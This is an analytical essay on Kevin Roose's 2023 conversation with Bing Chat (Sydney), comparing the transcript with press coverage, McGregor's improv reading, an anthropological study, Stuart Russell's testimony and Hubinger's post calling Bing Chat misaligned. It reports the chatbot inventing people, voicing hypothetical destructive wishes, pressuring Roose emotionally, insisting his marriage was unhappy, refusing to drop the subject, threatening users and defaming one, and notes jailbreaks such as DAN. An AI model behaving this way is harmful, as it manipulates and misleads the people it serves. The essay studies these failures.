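Roose turned to a lighter topic and asked Bing Chat about its favourite Microsoft and OpenAI employees, then about the lower-level ones who had built it. It named Alice, Bob and Carol, stock names in computer science examples, and gave each hobbies and a funny story. When Roose said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, Bing Chat wrote that the names were false because its makers did not want it to know who they were. Roose said this was unfair and asked how it felt. It wrote that it felt used, lied to and hurt. He suggested that its makers were probably scared it would become powerful and betray them, and it agreed, adding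 that they did not love it enough.

This may be the most moving part of the transcript, and its grievance is based on three people Bing Chat had almost certainly invented a few messages earlier. Roose introduced the ideas of unfairness and fear of betrayal, and the chatbot elaborated on both.

After the answer about bank and nuclear plant employees had vanished, Roose asked Bing Chat to repeat it without breaking its rules. It gave a vague reply that ended by asking whether he believed it, trusted it and liked it. He answered, "i trust you and i like you!" Bing Chat wrote that he was one of its favourite users and made it feel alive. It asked whether it could ask him a question, tell him a secret or give him a hug. He wrote that any of these would do, but suggested, "maybe start with a secret? something you've never told anyone." Bing Chat spent a whole reply building up to the secret and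 asked whether he was sure. When he said yes, it wrote that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him.

In the column Roose wrote that this happened "out of nowhere". The phrase also appears in the newspaper's introduction to the transcript, and he had already used it in the conversation, five messages after the declaration. He was right that he had neither flirted nor asked about love, but the phrase leaves out much of what came before. Roose had offered friendship, quarrelled and made up with the chatbot, taken its side against its makers, told it that he trusted and liked it, and asked for something it had never told anyone. In a novel, a character who reached that point would quite likely confess to a crime or to being in love. The column says that after about an hour "Bing's focus changed" and it wanted to tell him a secret. Bing Chat did offer the secret first, but the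 column omits that Roose chose it and that he had reassured the chatbot just before.

The secret had two parts. The first was the name Sydney, which Roose had typed in his third message. The name and the instruction to keep it secret were also in the system prompt, so a model that had to produce a secret at this point already had one in its context.

Sydney's description of its true self also came from Microsoft's rules. It wrote that it was really a system for "creative, interesting, entertaining and engaging" responses, not "informative, visual, logical and actionable" ones. Both sets of adjectives, apart from "creative", come from neighbouring rules in the leaked prompt that McGregor reprints. Sydney's statement that it was "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex", a model for writing computer code, was probably wrong as well, since Microsoft had described a newer and more powerful model. The name,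 the secrecy and much of the character came from the rules, so it is hard to see in this a self that the rules were holding down.

### Six attempts to change the subject

Roose sent seventeen more messages after the chatbot declared its love. In eight, he kept talking about love, for instance by asking why the chatbot loved him, calling the situation weird, or protesting that he was married. In six, he tried to change the subject.

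| Attempt | What Roose proposed | A question about the chatbot itself? | Love in the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How it felt about its new role in a search engine | Yes | Yes: it hated the role and cared only about him |
| 2 | Any other topic | No | Yes: it apologised, then proposed talking about love |
| 3 | Films | No | Yes: it wanted to watch romantic ones with him |
| 4 | Its favourite science-fiction film | Yes | Yes: it disliked such films because they were not about love |
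| 5 | The programming languages it knew | Yes | Yes: after Python, C++ and Java came the "language of love" |
| 6 | Help with buying a rake, in search mode | No | No |

Roose wrote in the column that Sydney returned to the subject of love no matter how hard he tried to change it, which is accurate for his first five attempts. The clearest example followed his second attempt, when he wrote that the conversation was getting a little uncomfortable. Bing Chat apologized and said it did not want to make him uncomfortable, but within a few lines it wrote that it wanted to "do love" with him.

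But three of those five attempts asked the chatbot about its own feelings, tastes or knowledge, and in the first Roose addressed it as Sydney. They changed the topic but still had the Sydney character answer. The request about the rake was the only one that asked for a different mode, and it worked. Bing Chat searched the web and wrote several paragraphs about tines, handles and types of grass, without mentioning love.

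Roose's column omits a remark he made at this point in the conversation. He thanked the chatbot, again calling it Sydney. It wrote that it was glad to help and asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He answered, "no, but i get the feeling you do." The chatbot then wrote that it wanted to love him and be loved by him. The column goes straight from the rake links to the statement that Sydney "still wouldn't drop its previous quest". Because of Roose's remark, nobody can tell whether the love talk would have come back by itself. A second shopping question would have been a better test.

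Bing Chat made its claims about Roose's marriage without any such prompting. Roose objected that he was married, and it replied that he was not happy and did not love his spouse. When he wrote that he and his spouse had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, it repeated his sentence with "lovely" changed to "boring," though it had no other information about the dinner.

Roose also writes that Sydney tried to convince him to leave his wife. Bing Chat wrote that he and his spouse didn't love each other and that he wanted and needed to be with it, but it never explicitly told him to leave her. Roose's paraphrase is fair, though many people remember it as a quotation.

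The repetition probably helped to keep the theme going. Starting with the second reply after the declaration, thirteen replies in a row ended by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked the chatbot. Many also built long chains of the form "you love me, because I love you". As these replies filled the model's context, another reply about love with the same ending became a likely continuation, and each one made the pattern longer.

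### The column's own caveats

Roose was more careful than his reputation from this episode suggests. He wrote that he had pushed Bing's AI out of its comfort zone to test its limits, that most users would ask for help with homework or shopping, and that Microsoft and OpenAI had restricted the first release because they knew it could be misused. He had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots. He recalled rolling his eyes when Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed in 2022 that one of the company's models was sentient, and wrote that Sydney was not sentient either.

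Near the end he suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies might have created a context that made unhinged replies more likely. He added that we may never know exactly why such models respond as they do. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the length and range of the chat might have contributed.

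So a reader who finished the column had the outline of a sensible explanation, but the caveats were less specific than the quotations. Saying that Roose pushed the chatbot does not show that he asked it to be unfiltered, told it that no rule stood in the way, or said he trusted it three messages before it declared its love. The transcript includes all of this, but it takes most of an hour to read and much of it is tedious.

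Roose wrote in his column that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these systems, and that he worried they would learn to influence people, sometimes towards harmful acts. This argument does not depend on the chatbot having a hidden self. The transcript gives his worry some support, since it contains nearly an hour of emotional pressure on a user who kept objecting. The pressure was clumsy and it failed, though Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards. He was a technology columnist with, by his account, a happy marriage, and a lonelier user might have been easier to influence.

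### McGregor's reading: a scene in improvised comedy

On 28 March 2023 McGregor went through the transcript on the blog of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In improvised comedy, performers are supposed to follow the "Yes, and" rule, accepting whatever premise a partner introduces and adding to it. He argues that a chatbot does much the same when it extends a text in the most expected direction.

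In McGregor's account, Microsoft created Sydney by priming the conversation with a system prompt. McGregor compares this to the improvisation game Party Quirks, in which guests arrive with secret instructions and the host has to guess them. If Microsoft had written that Sydney was a one-armed German astronaut, the model would have combined what it had learned about astronauts, Germans and people with one arm. Roose's messages then added to the script and turned Sydney into what McGregor calls "Sydney noir". To answer Roose's question about Jung, the model had to combine the idea of a dark hidden personality with the idea of a chatbot, and fiction about dangerous AI offered plenty of material for this.

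His account is most useful on the deleted answers. He assumes that when the filter replaces an answer with a stock refusal, the refusal enters the conversation history and the model treats it as one of its own lines. The model then has to continue a text with three conflicting demands: Microsoft's instructions to be helpful and positive, Roose's request for a dark hidden self, and a refusal to discuss the topic. A character who is helpful, has dark thoughts and doesn't want to talk about them is very close to the Sydney of the quarrel. As Roose added more messages, the refusals made up less of the text and lost their influence. McGregor could not see Microsoft's software, so this is a guess, but it accounts for the otherwise puzzling claim that the chatbot had stopped because it felt uncomfortable.

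McGregor explains much less about the final part of the conversation. He writes that declarations of love despite attempts to redirect the conversation are a common type of exchange on the internet, and that the earlier conversation had primed Sydney to get stuck in one. This describes the result more than it explains it. An improviser who follows "Yes, and" should accept a partner's offer to talk about films. Bing Chat accepted the offer for one line and then returned to love, so something gave the old premise more influence than the new one. The amount of repeated love talk is a plausible cause, but McGregor does not develop this explanation.

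He also claims that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet can explain every response after the opening. Human speech on the internet is so broad a category that it is hard to imagine a reply that would count against him. In a note at the end, he adds that the conversation was so long that the software had probably started to drop some of the text. If it had dropped the system prompt, that would help to explain the loss of control. But Sydney's confession, in the forty-fourth reply, uses the phrase "informative, visual, logical and actionable", which appears nowhere earlier in the visible conversation. This suggests that the prompt was still there, unless the model had learned the phrase in training.

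McGregor still does not excuse Microsoft. He advises readers to treat a system's outputs as the intentional result of whichever person or company is responsible for moderating them, and warns against holding the chatbot responsible. "Intentional" is too strong a word for replies that Microsoft's own filter was deleting, but he is right to hold the company responsible.

### The linguistic-anthropological reading

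In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) analyze the same transcript with tools for studying human conversation. They work in anthropology, science studies and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They try to describe only the language, without referring to what Roose or the chatbot might have felt. They read the conversation as a drama in two acts. Roose first presses the chatbot to reveal hidden feelings until it accuses him of manipulation, and then the chatbot keeps declaring its love for him until he accuses it of manipulation too.

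They start from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, in which conversation consists of small routines, each with a response that the culture prefers. The preferred response to a question is an answer, and someone who can't give one is expected to soften the refusal with an apology or a reason. When Roose asks Bing Chat for its code name, it apologises and explains that the information is confidential, but Roose often doesn't answer the chatbot's questions about himself.

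The deleted answers fit the same framework. People who notice trouble in a conversation, such as a slip or an offensive remark, usually try to correct it, which conversation analysts call repair. If the other person accepts the repair, the conversation continues, but if they reject it, an argument tends to follow. Jones and colleagues treat a deletion as a repair and Roose's demands to see the deleted text as a rejection, so the angry replies come where they would between two people.

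To explain the declaration of love, Jones and colleagues point to Sydney's question "Can I tell you a secret?" Analysts call such an opening a pre-sequence, because it gets the listener to agree to a change of topic before hearing the new one. Roose agreed. He had also spent the whole conversation asking for secrets and offering friendship, and a confession of secret love responds to both. Jones and colleagues call the declaration precipitous but well introduced, and reject the idea that it was an anomaly.

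They analyze repetition most closely. Early on, Bing Chat's habit of repeating Roose's words sounds mechanical, and they compare it to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Later, Bing Chat keeps the frame of Roose's sentence but changes one element to turn it against him. When he calls the declaration "pretty weird", the chatbot calls it "pretty normal". When he accuses it of love-bombing, which means overwhelming someone with affection to manipulate them, it writes that people sometimes do something called "love-learning", then coins "love-teach" and "love-grow". Its remark about the boring Valentine's dinner uses the same technique. They note that people use this kind of repetition both in arguments and in lovers' talk, and conclude that the model had learned a good deal about how both genres work.

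This explains the declaration better than McGregor's account does, since it identifies the particular lines that led up to it. It also explains that the replies felt so personal because each one used the words Roose had just written.

Jones and colleagues get some details wrong. They write that Roose ignored the chatbot's questions about himself throughout the first act. He did respond once, saying that he was happy to talk about his own happiness and shadow self but would like to ask more questions first, and the chatbot agreed. They also write that he apologised for not being a "better friend", a phrase that isn't in the transcript. Neither error affects their main argument. They acknowledge that their explanation of the declaration remains conjecture without access to the inside of the model.

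Jones and colleagues leave a larger gap in their analysis of the second act. They apply politeness theory closely to Roose's conduct in the first act but much less to the chatbot's in the second, where they mostly admire its inventiveness. Under their framework, a request to change an uncomfortable topic calls for a new topic or at least a softened refusal, but Bing Chat repeatedly apologised and carried on. The model's ability to produce convincing lovers' talk explains the style of its replies, but not why it continued when Roose kept asking it to change the subject.

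### What the makers intended, what Roose invited and whether there was a goal

Bing Chat was misaligned in the loose sense, since Microsoft plainly did not intend this conversation. Its filter deleted three of the answers, and Roose said on The New York Times's podcast *The Daily* that something was going on that he did not think Microsoft "intended to build into a search engine".

Bing Chat's refusal to change the subject is better evidence of misalignment than its dark speeches, which are quoted more often. It described a destructive shadow self because its user asked it to, but it failed both him and Microsoft when it would not talk about something else at his request. A search assistant that can't leave a topic after five requests is defective, whether or not it has a hidden self.

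How much Roose prompted Bing Chat's behavior varied from stage to stage. He deliberately drew out the dark wishes at length, and said so. Bing Chat offered to share a secret, and he accepted and specified what kind he wanted. He didn't ask for love, although he had done much to make a declaration likely. Bing Chat's persistence in declaring its love and its claims about his marriage went directly against what he was typing, so they deserve the most weight as evidence of how the system could behave. That evidence is still imperfect because he also kept asking about the love, as a curious journalist would, and both his questions and his objections gave the model more text about love.

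The possibility that the system was pursuing a goal is harder to dismiss here than in the other cases from that week. Bing Chat changed its replies when Roose resisted, as a system with a real goal would. It answered each objection with a counter-argument and returned to love even when the topic was films or programming languages. Anyone reading the replies as they arrived, as Roose did, must have had a strong impression that the system had a will.

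But the changes were shallow. Most replies inverted Roose's last sentence and returned to the same formulas, growing more repetitive without becoming more persuasive. A suitor who learned that his attentions were making someone uncomfortable would at least try a different approach. When Roose objected that the chatbot didn't even know his name, it could have asked for it or used its search engine to look him up. Instead, it wrote that it didn't need to know his name because it knew his soul. That line would suit a character in a romance, but it was a poor way to win over this particular man. When he asked about rakes, the replies showed no sign of the supposed aim until he brought it up again.

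This evidence favours role-play over a lasting goal as the explanation, but it comes from one conversation. The transcript can't show whether Bing Chat would have declared its love to people who had not first spent an hour talking with it about friendship and secrets.

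## How other outlets retold the conversation and explained alignment

Most people who heard about Roose's conversation probably got a much shorter version than the transcript. Roose wrote one of the shortest himself, in a tweet quoted near the top of TheBlaze's *'I want to be powerful'*. He said the AI had told him its real name, "detailed dark and violent fantasies, and tried to break up my marriage". Townhall's *A Reporter's Conversation With Bing's New Chatbot Was So Creepy* opens with the fantasies and the marriage in the same order. The tweet fairly describes how the evening felt to him but leaves out what he had typed.

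### What seven reports kept and left out

A retelling could leave out four facts that change how the episode looks: Roose brought up the idea of a shadow self, Bing Chat stated its wishes conditionally, it could not act on them, and it asked him to drop the subject.

The table below compares seven reports on these points. Fortune covered the transcript on the morning of 17 February (Pringle, 2023, *‘I want to be alive 😈’*) and returned to it a day later (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*). The British radio station LBC published Hockaday's *Rogue AI chatbot declares love for user* on 17 February. The Ringer published part of Thompson's podcast interview with Roose the following week. Three conservative American outlets, TheBlaze, Townhall and Fox News, treated the column as fresh news. The reports are evidence of how the story spread, but the transcript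 is the better authority where they differ from it.

"No" in the table means that the report does not mention the fact.

| Report | Roose introduced the shadow self | The wishes were conditional | Bing Chat could not act on them | Bing Chat asked to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pringle | Yes | Only the destructive acts | No | No, but it called Roose manipulative |
| Hockaday | Yes, as a trick | Once, in the word "hypothetical" | No | No |
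| Mollman | No, but Roose pushed the system | Does not describe the wishes | No | No |
| The Ringer | Yes | At first, then "desires" | No | No |
| Fox News | Yes | In the text, not in the headline | No | No |
| Townhall | Yes, quoting Roose | Yes, quoting Roose | No | No |
| TheBlaze | Yes | In the text, not in the headline | No | Yes |

Six of the seven reports mention the shadow self, more than one would expect from the episode's reputation. Hockaday even wrote that Roose had "tricked" the chatbot, which is too strong, since Roose asked openly and Bing Chat called its answer an experiment.

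The reports preserved the condition less well. Most keep some trace of it, often a single "if" or "would" in the middle of the text. But the four headlines that mention a wish all leave the condition out, so someone who saw only the headlines would have thought that a chatbot wanted to be alive or to steal nuclear codes.

None of the seven told readers that Bing Chat could not do the things it described. Roose had said so in a parenthesis in his column. Townhall quoted that part of the column at length but left out the parenthesis, perhaps only to save space, and resumed at "Also, the A.I. does have some hard limits". Townhall and Fox News did both quote Roose's worry that such systems might "eventually grow capable" of dangerous acts, so a careful reader could infer that Bing Chat was not yet capable of them.

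Only TheBlaze reported that Bing Chat wanted to leave the topic. It wrote that the chatbot "ended the conversation about its shadow self", although Roose pressed it twice more before he apologised and moved on. Pringle reported that the chatbot accused Roose of manipulation but left out the pleas that came with the accusation, so the accusation looks like a sudden change of mood. Pringle and the three conservative outlets all quoted from the transcript, where the pleas are easy to find.

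Some retellings also exaggerated what had happened. According to Hockaday, the chatbot revealed a "secret desire for unleashing nuclear war and the destruction of mankind". The transcript's summary of the deleted answer mentions stealing nuclear codes, but not nuclear war or the end of mankind. TechBriefly (2023) wrote that the chatbot had "repeatedly persuaded" Roose to leave his wife, which implies that it succeeded. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist* (Pringle, 2023), a second Fortune story on 17 February, had a headline warning that the chatbot "wants you to leave your partner". This presented Roose's experience as the way the product treated its users in general.

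This sample of seven reports cannot show what the coverage as a whole was like. All seven are in English, two come from the same magazine, and three come from one side of American politics. We found no survey or content analysis that isolates the coverage of this conversation, though one may exist.

*Bing's New AI Bot Issues Strange Responses, Threats to Journalists*, from AllSides, a site that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news side by side, briefly compared the coverage. It featured Fox News, one centrist report and one left-leaning report, and concluded that outlets across the spectrum had covered the disturbing replies but treated them as somewhat unsurprising. It gave no counts and did not describe a method. Roose had written that if Bing Chat could take any action to satisfy its shadow self, it "would want to do things like engineer a deadly virus", but the AllSides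 summary started its quotation at "it would want" and left out the condition.

### How "I want to be alive" lost its condition

When Roose asked Bing Chat to tap into its shadow self, it introduced its answer with "If I have a shadow self, I think it would feel like this". After some complaints about being tired, it wrote 21 sentences beginning with "I want to", the fifth of which was "I want to be alive". Later ones expressed wishes to taste things, smell things and hear music, but no headlines mentioned these. Three more sentences then made the answer hypothetical again, beginning with "That's what my shadow self would feel like."

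The famous sentence has an "if" before it and a "would" after it, so it is part of a hypothetical answer. Similarly, suppose someone asks a friend what she would say to her boss if she hated her job, and she answers, "I'm sick of this place and I want your chair." A colleague who overheard only the answer could quote her exactly and still wrongly conclude that she hates her job.

Roose's column kept the "if" but ended the quotation at "alive", which made the fifth of 21 wishes read as a climax and left out the closing sentences. On the same day, The New York Times used the line alone as the headline for the transcript, followed by a devil emoji. Under that headline, the newspaper wrote that the chatbot "had a desire to be destructive". In the episode summary for its podcast, which PlayPodcasts' *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast* reproduces, it wrote that the chatbot told Roose "it wanted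 to be human". The New York Times, like other outlets, therefore published a simplified version of the story.

Pringle's headline the next morning opened with the quotation and the emoji, then reported that Bing "is now telling users it loves them". In her text, the chatbot asks Roose not to judge it "before revealing it wants to be free, powerful, and independent", and then "reveals it wants to be alive". The verb "reveals" matters more than the missing "if", because people can only reveal what is already there, so a reader who accepts the verb also accepts that the chatbot had a hidden wish. Pringle also left out the disclaimer about "the real me" that follows the request not to be judged in the transcript.

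Also on 17 February, *This AI chatbot says it wants to be alive* (Ascott, 2023) turned the quotation into reported speech. TheBlaze's headline dropped "says" and stated that Microsoft's chatbot "wants to be alive", though the article quotes the "if" in full. The outlets probably shortened the same passage separately rather than copying one another, because several of the writers had clearly read the transcript. The condition was the easiest part to leave out. By 24 February, Fortune (2023) reported in part of a sentence that the chatbot had said "it wanted to escape its search-engine confines".

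Restoring the "if" would make the quotation accurate but would not fully correct the misunderstanding, because even an unconditional sentence would be weak evidence of a wish. The declaration of love had no condition, so the headlines about it accurately reported what Bing Chat wrote. Readers also needed some reason to doubt that such sentences describe the system at all. Fox News quoted Roose's statement that Sydney was not sentient, but only near the end of its article.

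### What the reports offered in place of alignment

None of the seven reports uses the word "alignment". Fox News mentioned the long debate over whether AI can produce independent thought, and recalled the Google engineer who had claimed that a chatbot was sentient. This draws readers' attention to whether Sydney was conscious, which is a separate question from whether Bing Chat did what Microsoft wanted. A machine can fail to do what its makers wanted without being conscious, as when a thermostat heats a house to 40°C.

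Mollman came closer to explaining alignment. He summarised OpenAI's 16 February post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT to predict text and how human reviewers then fine-tune the model under written guidelines. This is a fair outline of how a developer tries to get the behaviour it intends, and the post's title is a real alignment question. But in Mollman's account, OpenAI used the outline to explain political bias. All he offered on Roose's conversation was the comment from Microsoft's Kevin Scott that teasing a model "down a hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality.

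### "A warning shot" in TIME

TIME introduced the term "aligning" in its article of 17 February, which reported von Hagen's hope that his experience would draw attention to "the urgent task of 'aligning' AI to human values". Most of the explanation came from Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI safety company Conjecture, who said more plainly that Sydney was "clearly not doing what we want it to do".

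Human values and what "we" want are different standards, although a search engine that threatens a student fails both. A debt collector's chatbot designed to frighten people into paying would do exactly what its maker wants, but few people would call it aligned with human values. The phrase "what we want" also doesn't specify who "we" are. TIME mentions DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that users typed to make ChatGPT produce material OpenAI forbids. When it worked, ChatGPT did what the user wanted but not what OpenAI wanted. Roose's request for an unfiltered shadow self worked in much the same way.

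TIME also explained RLHF, comparing it to training a dog with treats and scolding. The comparison is fair for a lay reader. But the article then describes the method as an attempt to reduce "thought processes" that lead to bad outcomes, which is misleading because RLHF rewards the model's replies.

This was close to Leahy's complaint. He said developers were "putting a nice little mask" with a smiley face on an alien system, and that an unexpected prompt could expose a "massive underbelly of insanity" behind it. He also said ideas like good and evil "don't really make sense" when applied to something so alien, so he did not mean that a hostile person was hiding there. But TIME's readers could easily have taken it that way, because a mask usually covers a face, and the article had already presented Sydney as a "strange alter ego" that von Hagen got Bing to reveal. The mask image also fits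 Sydney badly, since much of that character came from Microsoft's own system prompt.

Leahy was also inconsistent about motives. He rejected the question of whether such systems are malevolent, but then spoke of their "inscrutable motives" and said that "we don't know what they want", both of which imply that the systems want something.

Leahy's best-known line was "Sydney is a warning shot", meaning a failure that does little damage but resembles a much worse one to come. Bing Chat did little damage compared with what Leahy feared, and TIME made clear that its capabilities were limited and that it was not Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. It is harder to judge whether Bing Chat's failure resembled the worse one. Leahy argued that Microsoft had released a system it could neither control nor understand, and that a race between companies would produce more such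 systems, better able to manipulate people and make plans.

That argument depends on developers' control improving more slowly than their systems' abilities, not on Sydney having had a goal. Leahy may have been right about this, but one chatbot's behaviour in one month could not show it, and TIME quoted nobody who disagreed with him. He told the magazine that Bing was the type of system he expected to "become existentially dangerous", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The article gave readers little to test this forecast against.

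### The American Spectator's case for bad behaviour

Some weeks later Alex Petropoulos, a writer with the commentary group Young Voices, gave the clearest definition of any of these journalists. In *Bing's New AI Assistant Went Rogue*, a short opinion piece in The American Spectator, he called Bing Chat's behaviour "unaligned" because it did not fit its creators' intentions. But he added that nobody could call its intentions misaligned, since it was incapable of having motivations of its own. General readers could have learned from this something close to the distinction between the loose and strict senses of misalignment.

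His reasons for denying that Bing Chat had goals are weaker than the definition. He wrote that its architecture was "next-level auto-predict", like a phone's next-word suggestions, and that the model was not powerful enough for independent goals. But the fact that the model was trained to predict doesn't tell us everything it had to learn to predict well, so it can't show that the model was incapable of having goals.

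Petropoulos also explained the threats as the chatbot "responding in kind to undesirable input". That describes von Hagen's case reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the user who asked an ordinary question about where *Avatar* was showing and provoked the chatbot only by being right about the year.

Later in the piece, Petropoulos used a different standard, writing that alignment work would ensure AI systems "actually do as they're told". By that standard the shadow-self speech was a success, at least for Roose, since he told Bing Chat to be unfiltered and it was. His earlier definition, based on the creators' intentions, gives a more sensible result.

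The article's most unusual claim is that it was "a good thing" that Bing Chat behaved so badly. Petropoulos wrote that only 400 people worldwide were working on AI safety, and he hoped for a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 pushed the United States to invest in science. He thought a chatbot was ideal for this because its replies can be outlandish enough to alarm people, while the worst it can do is "write nasty messages". He and Leahy both saw the episode as a warning, but Petropoulos was more cheerful about it.

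This is partly right, because a failure that everybody can read is easier to learn from than one buried in a company's test results, and very few people were hurt. But nasty messages can do real damage when they falsely accuse a named person, as Bing Chat's did. As evidence that the warning had worked, Petropoulos noted that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published alignment strategies in the weeks since. In the same sentence he wrote that their safety teams "had already been developing" them, so at most Bing Chat affected when the companies published them, and he gave no evidence that it did.

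The benefit of the attention also depends on what people learned. Readers of his article would have got a usable idea of alignment. Someone who had seen only the claim that a chatbot "wants to be alive" might have been just as worried about AI, but because it might be conscious or suffering.

### Stuart Russell's written testimony

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with more than 40 years in AI research, testified at a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he used Roose's conversation to support his argument that language models may be forming objectives of their own and that nobody has a way to find out what these are. None of the press reports had made this claim so precisely.

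Russell bases his argument on how language models are trained. They learn to imitate human writing, and people choose their words to achieve goals, such as winning an argument, selling a product, gaining public office or persuading someone to marry them. He suggests treating each goal as a "mode" of writing. A model trained on many languages learns a separate mode for each, even when the training data mixes them, so he thinks it reasonable to expect a model to learn goal-seeking modes too. Once a conversation activates one, the model will tend to choose its words "so as to achieve the corresponding goal".

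Russell writes that this effect is "quite apparent" in Roose's transcript, where something "appears to activate the 'marry me' goal". He quotes four passages of Sydney's declarations of love and describes how it kept returning to the subject.

The proposal has the advantage of not requiring a permanent hidden self, because Russell expects a model's goals to conflict and to depend on the conversation so far. The same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. The proposal also explains Bing Chat's persistence better than McGregor's comparison with improvised comedy does, because someone who is trying to win a person's love has a reason to resist a change of subject. Russell thinks the danger lies in machines' competence, as it does for a chess player who faces a stronger program. He rejects the idea that it lies in machines becoming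 conscious, and blames films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* for spreading that idea.

Russell's account of the evidence is less careful. He never mentions the shadow self, Roose's request for a secret or the message in which Roose wrote that he trusted and liked the chatbot. His phrase "something in the conversation" is therefore vaguer than necessary, and a senator who read only the testimony could not know how much Roose had contributed. In a footnote, Russell does urge readers to consult the original.

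Russell also gives garden rakes as an example of Roose's failed attempts to change the subject, but asking for help with a rake was the one attempt that worked. This matters for his argument, because a goal that disappears when the user asks a shopping question is rather weak.

"Quite apparent" is also too strong. The model could have learned how people in love sound, or it could have chosen its words for their likely effect on the listener. Russell's argument depends on the second explanation, but the transcript fits the first better. For example, Russell quotes the line about knowing Roose's soul, which suited a romance but was a poor way to win Roose over.

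Still, the difference between imitating persuasion and having a goal may shrink as models improve. A model that imitates persuasion well will persuade people whether or not anything inside it deserves to be called a goal, just as an actor who plays a salesman convincingly enough will sell some cars. Russell's practical concern therefore holds despite the problems with his reading of Roose's transcript. He was worried about chatbots that talk to hundreds of millions of people every day, and gave the example that they could gradually increase hostility towards China and make nuclear war more likely "for no good reason".

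Russell presented this as a problem of control and compared it with what he calls the King Midas problem, in which people give an AI system the wrong objective and it pursues that objective faithfully. Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell considers language models worse in one respect, since their makers don't know what the objectives are. He proposes that a model may pursue human-like goals on behalf of humans "but not on its own behalf". Bing Chat's declarations of love fail this test because they served neither Roose nor Microsoft, but its shadow-self speech at least gave Roose what he had asked for.

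Little of Russell's advice to the Senate depended on the conversation. He recommended licensing AI providers, creating a new regulatory agency and requiring a reliable means of shutting systems down. He also wrote that systems that defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". Bing Chat's murder accusation against O'Brien would have broken that rule whatever goals the model had, if any. Russell's examples, however, were ChatGPT's false claims about an American law professor and an Australian mayor.

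## Why specialists called Bing Chat misaligned, and what may have caused it

On 15 February 2023, the day before Roose's column came out, Evan Hubinger published *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post. Hubinger had co-written an Anthropic paper on how language models behave as they get larger. His readers already used "misaligned" in their own work, and some told him he was using it wrongly.

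### Hubinger's examples

The post is mostly a list of screenshots, which grew to eleven entries as Hubinger added to it. Von Hagen's exchange and the argument about *Avatar* come first. In one of the less famous entries, Bing Chat told a user that it did not care whether they were alive or dead. In another, it called someone its enemy for pointing out that it was vulnerable to prompt injection.

Hubinger could not be certain that every example was real. He included only those with screenshots, and thought their shared faults, including a characteristic repetitiveness, would be hard for a person to fake. Those faults are reasonable evidence that the early examples were real, but weaker evidence for later ones, because by then anybody could copy the style.

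thezvi based the examples in his newsletter on the list, shortening them for readability, so a good deal of the specialist commentary that month started from one researcher's selection.

Hubinger was mainly surprised by "how bad the fine-tuning done by Microsoft/OpenAI appears to be". Users had found plenty of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions) for ChatGPT since its release at the end of November, but he thought the Bing examples were definitely worse. He wrote that he didn't know why, but offered a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat might run on a newer, larger model and that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models.

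### The dispute over the word "misaligned"

The most detailed objection under the post came from a commenter who thought calling these examples misalignment was probably a mistake. He argued that a model's sentences need not have anything to do with what the network is computing. In his view, Bing Chat's statement that its rules were more important than not harming von Hagen did not show that it would harm anyone to protect the rules, or even that it was internally aware of them. He would call an output misaligned if it caused real harm, such as driving a reader to suicide, or if the system had optimised it to cause such harm, even unsuccessfully. He thought most of the screenshots were just a dramatic show of being misaligned.

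Another commenter suggested calling a system misaligned when it does things its designers tried to prevent. The critic fully agreed that Bing Chat was misaligned by that standard. Hubinger replied that he had used this standard, meaning misaligned relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. So the two men agreed about Bing Chat more than the argument suggests, because Hubinger was using the loose sense of the word and his critic was using something close to the strict one.

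They still disagreed about how much a threat reveals. One commenter found it very hard to believe that a person who says they are trying to kill you has given you no strong evidence of it, because people who aren't trying to kill you hardly ever say so. The critic answered that the right comparison was with an actor playing a villain. The disagreement is easier to settle with Bayes' rule in its odds form. If $s$ is the threatening sentence, then

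$$\frac{P(\text{intent} \mid s)}{P(\text{no intent} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{intent})}{P(\text{no intent})} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{intent})}{P(s \mid \text{no intent})}.$$

Suppose the odds that a speaker intends murder are 1 to 1,000 before anyone speaks. If the sentence is a hundred times as likely to come from someone who intends murder as from someone who doesn't, the odds rise to 1 to 10, which is high enough to justify leaving the room. If it is only twice as likely, they rise to 1 to 500.

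Actors belong in the "no intent" group, but they make up a tiny part of it among people on the street, so a threat from a stranger is alarming. A language model has learned from a great many novels, scripts and online quarrels, and it can write a villain's lines when the context fits. For such a system $P(s \mid \text{no intent})$ is much higher, so the threat changes the odds much less. The critic was therefore right that Bing Chat's threats were weak evidence of intent, but they were still some evidence. A third commenter would have bet fairly heavily against any threatening intent behind the words, but he knew of no principled way to tell a hallucination from goal-directed thinking inside a network, and he thought it overconfident to say that the threats did not imply intent at all.

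### Were the hostile examples over-selected?

The critic also objected to the choice of examples. If the list was meant to show Bing Chat doing things Microsoft did not want, he would have expected mostly made-up sources, which were probably far more common than threats. Almost every example showed hostility, so he thought readers would misinterpret the list, and he recommended using fewer hostile ones.

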